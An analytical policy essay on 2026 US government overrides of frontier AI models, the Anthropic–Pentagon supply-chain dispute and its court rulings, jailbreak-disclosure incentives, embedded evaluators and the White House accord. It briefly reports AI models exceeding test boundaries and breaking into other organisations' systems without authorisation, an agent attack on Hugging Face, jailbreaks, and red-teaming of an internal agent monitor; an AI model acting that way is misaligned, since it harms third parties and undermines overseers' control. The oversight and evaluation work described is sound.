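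The main argument against letting officials choose the customers is that early access is valuable. Suppose two firms sell tools that search for software flaws, and only one can use a new model for its first month. That firm can find flaws its competitor misses and advertise this to the competitor's customers. RUSI notes that being named a trusted partner may have commercial value. Whoever controls the list can therefore reward friends and punish critics, and the administration's public remarks about Anthropic's attitude give companies reason to worry about this. Secrecy adds to this worry. Fortune (2026) reported in August that neither the public nor much of the industry knew who the trusted partners were. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had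 largely missed the preview of it.

A defender of official selection can fairly reply that a developer's private list gives the firms on it the same advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the start, and security firms outside the programme did not. But a firm turned away by Anthropic can apply to OpenAI. If the same officials approve both lists, a firm they refuse once may lose access to both developers' models, and the government may also be that firm's regulator or largest customer.

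Selecting customers by name is also impractical for large numbers of applicants. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will need the most advanced cyber tools. If officials checked 100 applicants a week, the first 100,000 would take about 19 years. Officials would have to publish criteria for developers to apply, and make individual decisions only in the few cases where they had intelligence about an applicant. A rejected company could then find out which criterion it had failed, unless the reason was secret.

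## When the government wants fewer restrictions than the developer

The officials who recalled Fable 5 and delayed GPT-5.6 wanted tighter limits than the developers had chosen. A few months earlier, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had wanted looser ones. It told Anthropic to drop its last limits on military use of Claude, and when the company refused, it excluded Claude from its supply chain. The department never obtained Claude on its own terms, so it did not strictly override Anthropic's decision, but it penalized the company heavily for refusing.

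### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the defence department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, under a looser usage policy than ordinary customers had. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

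The department accepted the limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about a new military platform called GenAI.mil, the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

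Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. His objection to mass surveillance was also partly technical, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But he also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A developer's tests can support a claim about reliability, but they provide little evidence about whether surveillance law is adequate, and Anthropic has no special authority on that subject.

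Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the local radio station WFMD. If that is true, the limits on these two uses would have restricted the department little in practice, and it was objecting mainly to a supplier setting them.

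Michael also complained that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael described it as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. An officer with minutes to respond to an attack can't wait for a company to take a call. Judge Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

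### From a deadline to a designation

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause.

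Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was treating Anthropic as both a danger and an essential supplier, and Lin later cited this contradiction as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

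Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for heavy users such as the department. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

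Some accounts date the designation to February and others to March because Hegseth announced it before formally making it. The legal designation dates from his formal determination on 3 March, a date confirmed in the caption of the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic received notice on 4 March. Michael's memorandum giving the reasons for the designation is dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had called his decision final.

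On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security in a memorandum. The next day, the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Refusing, excluding and compelling

When a buyer and a seller can't agree on terms, either can walk away. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to one. According to *D.C. Circuit Review*, a report on the case from the legal blog Notice & Comment, the department invoked a rarely used statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

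Exclusion hurts a company far more than losing a contract, because the company can no longer compete even for work where the customer would accept its terms, and other contractors have to stop using its products. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept contracts that he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before other orders. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic but did not. An order might have had to do little more than cancel two contract terms, because Claude Gov had no technical barrier to the uses they restricted. If the department had wanted a model that no longer refused certain tasks, Anthropic's researchers would have had to train one, which is a much larger demand than filling an order early. No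 court had to decide whether the Act allows the government to cancel such terms or to require a company to train a new model.

Trump and Hegseth came close to compelling Anthropic to help with the transition. Hegseth's post declared that the company would continue to serve the department for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful. Anthropic had already offered to help, so nobody tested that threat.

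### Two laws against sabotage

The department relied on two supply-chain laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The older one, section 3252 of the military code, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that the globalised technology industry had made defence systems vulnerable. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously alter or "otherwise subvert" them. In its 2012 instructions, the department said the threat came from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements.

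The other, section 4713 of the procurement code, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition covers "any person", not only an adversary, who may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. An excluded company can petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

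Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. Between them, the courts have ruled on four government measures:

| Measure | What it did | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | California court: unlawful retaliation, imposed without due process |
| Hegseth's post of 27 February | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | California court: unlawful on the same grounds, and beyond the secretary's powers |
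| Section 3252 designation of 3 March | Excluded Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems | California court: set aside |
| Section 4713 determination of 3 March | Removed Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work for it | D.C. Circuit: upheld, 2–1; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

### The California ruling

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) reported that she rejected what she called the "Orwellian notion" behind branding an American company a potential adversary. Her final judgment on 27 August favoured Anthropic on nearly every claim, but she rejected its argument that Trump had violated the separation of powers and ruled for some agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps.

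A company that claims retaliation under the First Amendment must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term would have led to the same assessment even if the company had kept quiet.

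Lin did not believe this. Anthropic had worked under the two limits for about two years while officials praised its products, and she found no mention of a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth had also attacked the company's ideology in the posts announcing the punishment.

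On due process, Lin found that officials had misunderstood the technology and that Anthropic could easily have corrected them. Michael feared that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before installing it.

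The government's remaining concern was that Anthropic might hide something in a future model. The concern has some basis, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But this is true of any AI supplier, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models, so its argument rested only on its distrust of Anthropic.

Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not fit section 3252's definition, which requires an adversary. The department admitted procedural errors, which she found were not harmless. The law requires the secretary to determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed which measures he had considered.

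### The appeals court ruling

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the section 4713 determination while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial harm to one company against court management of military technology during an active conflict. The ban under that law therefore stayed in force while Lin's injunction blocked the other measures.

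On 25 September the court ruled for the department by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks is a way to "manipulate" its design and operation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that whether the statute applies depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

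Lin had described the two disputed limits as purely contractual, while Katsas relied on restrictions that Anthropic builds into its models. Both descriptions can be accurate, because only the contract prohibited the two uses, but Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some other requests. In 2025, a commercial version refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that a future Claude would refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary.

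The court also accepted that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, it credited Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow and costly review of each system that used Claude. It doubted that the label had hurt Anthropic much, because the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

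Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and should cover only subversive or deceptive ones. She warned that under the majority's reading, officials could exclude any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction they disliked.

Her warning applies especially to AI. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so each could fall within the majority's definition, and the secretary would choose which ones to exclude. He must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would work. But the second condition protects suppliers very little if a wish for a clean break is enough to meet it. National Law Review's analysts think the definition might even cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

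### How far the two rulings conflict

The rulings are compatible because Congress worded the two statutes differently. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that Anthropic lacked the bad motive that section 3252 requires.

The courts did disagree on the Constitution. Lin thought Anthropic should have had a hearing before the government acted, while the majority thought a later opportunity to respond was enough because officials needed to act quickly. The evidence on urgency favors Lin, because the department gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude and Michael was still negotiating after Hegseth signed the determination.

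The evidence on retaliation is more mixed. The majority found that the department removed Claude because Anthropic refused a contract term. Officials had tolerated years of advocacy by the company and kept pursuing a deal after it published articles calling for limits on AI. Each court can find support in Michael's memorandum, which says the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and rose again when the company went to the press.

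The two courts were also judging different measures. A department that wants software without usage limits has an ordinary reason to stop buying software that has them. That reason doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a military contractor could not use it for unrelated work. Punishment that broad is harder to explain as a disagreement about contract terms.

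In practice, even the narrower ban may affect more than the work it covers. National Law Review says it applies to contractors through clauses in individual contracts that forbid using Anthropic's products "as part of the performance of the contract". It is unclear whether that includes a personnel system that runs on Claude, so some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe, voluntarily doing much of what Hegseth could not lawfully order.

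Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to accept, because the majority's definition could cover so many suppliers. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was apparently still pending at the start of December, and the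 department's ban remained in force.

### OpenAI's agreement and Memorandum 11

OpenAI signed a contract for AI services on classified systems the day after the action against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. OpenAI presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause, since Hegseth's January instruction applied to every AI contract. According to the California court's record, Amodei attacked the deal in a leaked memorandum, dismissing a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater".

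Amodei is a competitor and wrote in anger, so his verdict is weak evidence without the technical details. A working safety layer could block requests that Anthropic's contract terms could only forbid. But if the department could get the filter removed whenever it judged a use lawful, OpenAI would have less control than Anthropic had on paper. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

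On 5 June 2026 the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (Forrest, 2026), the memorandum makes it government policy to "accelerate the development and use of AI for national security applications" and refers to uses that protect troops and reduce harm to civilians. The provisions Forrest describes favour wider military use in general terms and set no rule about a supplier's limits. The specific demand comes from Hegseth's January instruction, which tells the department's officials what to put in their contracts. A developer can still decline to sign, but doing so will lose it more work as the government buys more AI.

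### Who should decide what a military may do with a model

Supporters of the department argue that elected officials and the commanders who answer to them should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed a brief supporting the department. Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier taking on critical work while keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders can't plan operations around a tool that its maker might withhold.

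Anthropic agreed with part of this. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. He claimed only a right not to sell Claude for uses that Anthropic believed the model could not perform safely. Similarly, a manufacturer that knows its brakes fail in deep snow may refuse to sell them for arctic vehicles without making the army's decisions about where to drive.

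The comparison works best when the army can buy brakes from another supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If that was true, Anthropic's limits only stopped the department from using Claude for certain lawful purposes, which it could still pursue with another vendor's model. The argument for compulsion would be much stronger if one company had the only model capable of an urgent defensive task. The department may have been closer to that situation for a few months in early 2026, because Anthropic had been the first frontier developer on classified networks and replacing Claude would take time. Anthropic had offered a transition period, which deals with that problem.

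The department also grows more dependent on a supplier after a contract begins. Once a model is part of a targeting or logistics system, a supplier that adds a new limit can disrupt operations, and the department would be right to insist on terms that prevent this. But Anthropic had disclosed its two limits from the start, and it was the department that wanted to change the terms.

Anthropic's position is most persuasive on autonomous weapons, where it relied on its own knowledge of how Claude fails. But military testers could check Claude's reliability themselves, and if they found it reliable enough for a particular weapon, the company would have to rely on its values instead. A private company may refuse a sale because of its values, but it has a weaker claim that officials should defer to them.

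### Was the June directive retaliation?

When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had been fighting the Defense Department for more than three months. Transformer's article *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, written just after the directive, said it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

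Several facts support the suspicion. Lin found that Trump and Hegseth had punished Anthropic for its speech in February and March, and Trump personally authorised the June restriction. An administration official complained to Axios that the company had "screwed" them. The government did nothing comparable about GPT-5.5, even though that model had a universal jailbreak. It also never published a technical case, which would have made the suspicion easier to dismiss.

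There is also evidence to the contrary. Relations had been improving, with "productive and constructive" talks between Amodei and the White House in April. According to reports that month, NASA and the Defense Department's own NSA had begun using Mythos. According to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026), Reuters reported in early June that the dispute was easing across parts of the government. The directive came from a different department, a day after Amazon's warning. Officials lifted it within three weeks, while the Pentagon's ban was still in force. Two weeks into the suspension, the White House asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the government, to limit GPT-5.6.

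Anthropic would have had trouble proving, under the test Lin applied, that the government retaliated against it in June. It could have pointed to Amodei's essay calling for mandatory testing, published two days earlier. But Amazon's report is a better explanation for the timing, and the published accounts of Lutnick's letter describe nothing like the February posts' attacks on Anthropic's ideology. The government could also have cited its request to OpenAI as evidence that it would have acted against any model this capable. Anthropic's best reply would have been that OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got a 90-minute ultimatum and a threat of prosecution.

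Hostility may well have made officials less patient that Friday and could explain why they moved so quickly from a phone call to an order, but the available evidence doesn't show that it was the reason they acted. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's lawsuit made Michael's memorandum and his friendly email of 4 March public. Anthropic did not sue over the June directive, so no court has made the Commerce Department produce its record.

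## What overrides do to voluntary testing and trust

Voluntary testing works only if developers tell officials things that could hurt their business. A developer that finds a jailbreak can report it or fix it quietly, and since June 2026 it has had to consider that the government might respond to a report by taking its product off sale. Amazon, not Anthropic, took the Fable 5 bypass to the White House, so the government did not punish a developer for its own honesty, but every developer could still see the risk of reporting a flaw in its safeguards.

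Government testers had published a similar finding earlier, without the same consequence. In November 2024 the American and British institutes released their first joint evaluation, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that jailbreaks produced "answers that should have been prevented", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. Anthropic said it was pleased to have worked with them. Officials had less to fear from that model, which completed only 36% of apprentice-level cyber tasks. Still, a developer that submitted a model for government testing in 2024 could expect nothing worse than criticism.

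### When reporting a flaw pays

Suppose a developer discovers a weakness in its safeguards that nobody else knows about. All the numbers here are invented:

- If the developer reports the flaw, there is a 20% chance that officials suspend the model.
- A suspension lasts 20 days and costs the developer $20 million a day.
- If the developer says nothing, there is a 30% chance that someone else finds the flaw and shows that the company knew.
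- Getting caught costs $200 million in fines, lost customers and any suspension that follows.

The expected cost of reporting is 20% of $400 million, or $80 million. The expected cost of silence is 30% of $200 million, or $60 million. A company that cared only about money would keep quiet. Reporting becomes the cheaper choice when

chance of suspension × days × daily cost < chance of discovery × cost of getting caught.

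| Change to the example | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80 million | $60 million | Silence |
| Chance of suspension falls to 10% | $40 million | $60 million | Reporting |
| Suspension lasts 10 days | $40 million | $60 million | Reporting |
| Officials restrict one feature, at $8 million a day | $32 million | $60 million | Reporting |
| Chance of discovery rises to 50% | $80 million | $100 million | Reporting |
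| Getting caught costs $300 million | $80 million | $90 million | Reporting |
| Suspension lasts 45 days | $180 million | $60 million | Silence |
| Chances of suspension and discovery both double | $160 million | $120 million | Silence |

The June directive probably raised both chances. Developers learned that officials would act on a jailbreak report and that a business partner might make the report instead. If both chances double, a developer's expected savings from staying silent grow from $20 million to $40 million.

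A law with deadlines might not make developers more willing to disclose flaws. The FRONTIER Act would let a provisional order last up to 45 days, and a developer that expected officials to use all 45 would have more reason to hide a flaw than in the original example. The bill would also require officials to lift an order once the developer meets stated conditions. That requirement would matter more than the deadline, because a company with a fix ready could expect a short suspension.

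Heavier penalties for concealment may also lead companies that fear punishment to test less, since a company can't conceal a flaw it never looked for. Officials could do more by saying in advance which flaws justify a suspension, so that developers could report minor ones without much risk. Governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, as Anthropic complained after the June suspension.

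The example leaves out any concern the company has for the people an attacker might hurt. It also assumes the company gets nothing in return for reporting, when government testers might help it find a better fix. Such concern and help would both make reporting more attractive, and may well explain why companies disclose flaws they could have hidden.

### What Anthropic promised when Fable 5 returned

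On 30 June, the day the Commerce Department lifted its controls, Anthropic published four commitments to the government:

1. **Early access.** When a model materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, designated officials get the model and its safeguards before broad release. Anthropic assigns technical staff to work with the testers.
2. **Rapid information sharing.** Anthropic investigates significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notifies officials and shares its new safeguards for independent testing. It also gives officials its threat intelligence reports before publication and takes part in the government's vulnerability clearinghouse.
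3. **Joint research.** Anthropic sets up teams to work on government priorities and provides computing power for government testing.
4. **A common industry standard.** Anthropic works with officials and competitors on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic had strong reasons to promise something. It had refused requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Bove, who cites Politico. The government then issued a binding order. Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares, and investors would worry about a company whose products the government might switch off. David Sacks had said publicly that he hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue so that officials could lift the control, according to InfoQ (2026). He mentioned only a fix, but Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which partly eased the ban, cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on releases.

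Most of what Anthropic promised was not new. The company had given government testers early access for nearly two years, and it says it had spent ten weeks working with officials on the approach behind Executive Order 14409. Amodei had called for mandatory testing two days before the directive. Anthropic would probably have offered much of this without a ban, though perhaps not on that date or with as much computing power and staff.

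None of the four commitments carries a penalty. Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are "significant", and "rapid" has no limit in hours or days. The company promised to let officials test a model before broad release, but not to wait for their approval or follow their advice. If Anthropic reported a jailbreak a week late, the government's obvious remedy would be another export control letter, which would be disproportionate. Anthropic's announcement lists no promises from officials in return, such as a minimum time to repair a flaw that the company reports itself.

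Anthropic also made it easier for outsiders to report problems. It opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and it planned a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. These steps should help Anthropic find flaws sooner. They also mean that more people outside the company know about each flaw, which makes it riskier for Anthropic to hide one.

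### Have developers shared less since June?

Companies have continued to disclose embarrassing incidents and findings. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended test boundaries. Three days later, it said it could not rule out a "critical" cyber rating for Astra. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

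This counts somewhat against the fear that what happened in June would silence developers, but even a selfish company would usually disclose incidents that others are likely to discover. When a model breaks into another company's network, the victim may find the evidence, and outside testers already knew about the incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 4 August. The Astra rating is better evidence, because OpenAI based it on internal evaluations and outsiders might not have learned of the result for some time.

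The public can't see the most informative cases, in which only the developer knows about a jailbreak and must decide whether to tell officials. A count of the jailbreaks each developer reported before and after June would help show how overrides affect voluntary testing, but Anthropic did not promise to publish one. Officials have made that effect harder to judge by stopping CAISI's reports on advanced American models.

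Access for government testers seems to have grown. OpenAI and Google gave officials new models before release in June and July. But a developer can give testers a model without telling them about a flaw it has already found.

Private evaluators have gained more visible access. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, it disclosed that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. In October, METR reported publicly that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several novel vulnerabilities. It also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November. So developers have at least let outsiders publish unwelcome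 findings since June, although these outsiders can't order a recall.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He gave two reasons for his proposals, the increasing use of AI to build new AI and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Neither reason concerned the June directive, so there is little basis for crediting the override with this pledge.

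Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the access, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported. The arrangements that followed are quite different:

| | METR at Anthropic, announced 15 October | Four assessors at OpenAI, agreed 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| **What they examine** | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Agreed topics, such as whether models could secretly work against their developers |
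| **Access** | Office space, company hardware and internal systems, roughly like Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers, depending on the project |
| **Limits** | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Short projects, no access to the company's Slack messages and limits on whom assessors can talk to |
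| **Publication** | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings; METR can dispute redactions publicly | Terms vary; Apollo will publish two reports, while Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, gives the details of Anthropic's arrangement. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, still needs approval to publish.

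In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the company has not kept Altman's promise. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main job Amodei had described. METR will study one large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Apollo can use information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These limits on Apollo are serious because an employee may be the first to notice a problem.

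OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers could also discourage its other staff from sharing bad news with an evaluator, whether or not it was justified. The three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and lost their jobs ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. They call the November arrangements a retreat from Altman's pledge, though as former employees in a dispute with the company they are not neutral.

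Even Anthropic's stronger arrangement is small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", pointing out that large banks get teams of resident examiners. Those examiners also work for a regulator that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish. But six people can still find undisclosed problems, and METR can publish without approval, a right it did not have at OpenAI in June.

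Evaluators may also depend financially on the developers they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, and a firm that hopes to sell more Claude projects has a reason to assess Anthropic leniently. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer with which they have other significant business.

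The public cannot enforce the September pledges. An evaluator may be able to enforce its own contract, for example if a developer blocks a report it had agreed to allow. California could enforce the evaluators' access if a developer wrote it into the framework it publishes under SB 53.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It calls for four layers of oversight in each company that trains and deploys frontier models. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

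In January, well before the first override, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had proposed rigorous outside assessment of leading developers' safety and security practices. The accord added a public promise from six chief rivals at once, which makes it harder for any of them to say that audits would put it at a disadvantage.

The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It also doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

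None of the four layers requires a company to tell the government about a flaw, and auditors report to the board committee. This could make employees more candid, since an engineer who tells an auditor about a jailbreak isn't directly inviting an export ban. But a company could also comply fully with the accord while officials learned nothing about its flaws.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and announced dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement:

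| Date | What the companies are to do | The White House's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "agreed to" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "agreed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "committed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "will aim to" |

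The dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. The accord is still not enforceable, since a company that misses a date breaks no law and the board review is only an aim.

A company could also meet the December deadline without accomplishing much. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports that the signatories stressed the importance of developing standards for auditing their internal controls, so they may hire auditors before anyone has agreed what a proper audit involves. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. OpenAI already presents its November agreements with four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, but those projects cover only selected parts of its work.

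### Requests from Congress and other governments

Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed Executive Order 14409 in June but also criticised it, according to Fortune (2026). House members have asked why CAISI stopped publishing and what authority Lutnick had for his letter. What the government discloses also affects companies, because a developer would find it easier to report a flaw if it could see how officials had handled earlier reports.

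The European Union requires developers to report serious incidents, which gives them more to lose if they stay silent. But the Commission can also ask for a recall, so reporting in Europe carries some of the same risk as reporting in the United States.

Other governments also depend on voluntary disclosure. Britain's institute tested an earlier Claude model before release and shared the results with its American counterpart, according to SC Media's 2024 article *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. Developers may now wonder whether British test findings will lead to an order from Washington. If they give British testers less access as a result, Britain loses information because of an American decision. Governments have also started to share bad news with each other. In his November essay, Amodei applauded White House steps to set up a hotline with China for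 reporting AI incidents.

In the same essay he asked for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and slow development of the most capable models. Thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that he regards these as a minimum and opposes a broad federal ban on stricter state laws. Such a law would require Anthropic and its competitors to do some of what Anthropic now does voluntarily.

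### Does the threat make promises more credible?

Companies can easily abandon a promise when it becomes inconvenient if there is no penalty for breaking it. *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that, after Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 companies whether they would keep the safety commitments they had made to President Biden. Only some said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Declining to comment doesn't mean they broke their promises, and Anthropic had just begun testing with the government that year. But companies may well take a promise more seriously when they know that officials can take their product off sale.

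The threat of an override gives companies a reason to be honest only if officials direct it at those that break their promises. In June, because of what a jailbreak might unlock, officials acted against a company that had let the government test its model before launch. OpenAI cooperated over GPT-5.6, but its customers still had to wait. Kessler's warning in July was for companies that stay outside the voluntary process. It gives them a reason to join, but it gives companies that have already joined no extra reason to be honest.

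People may be able to trust promises made under the threat even if those promises aren't voluntary. Critics of the threat conclude that such promises are neither voluntary nor trustworthy, and they are largely right that the promises aren't voluntary, at least for Anthropic in June, which made its commitments while officials controlled whether it could sell its best products. But people can trust a restaurant's kitchen because an inspector visits, even if the owner would rather keep the inspector out. Likewise, METR's findings about Anthropic are useful whatever Anthropic's motives for letting METR in, as long as METR can see enough and publish what it finds.

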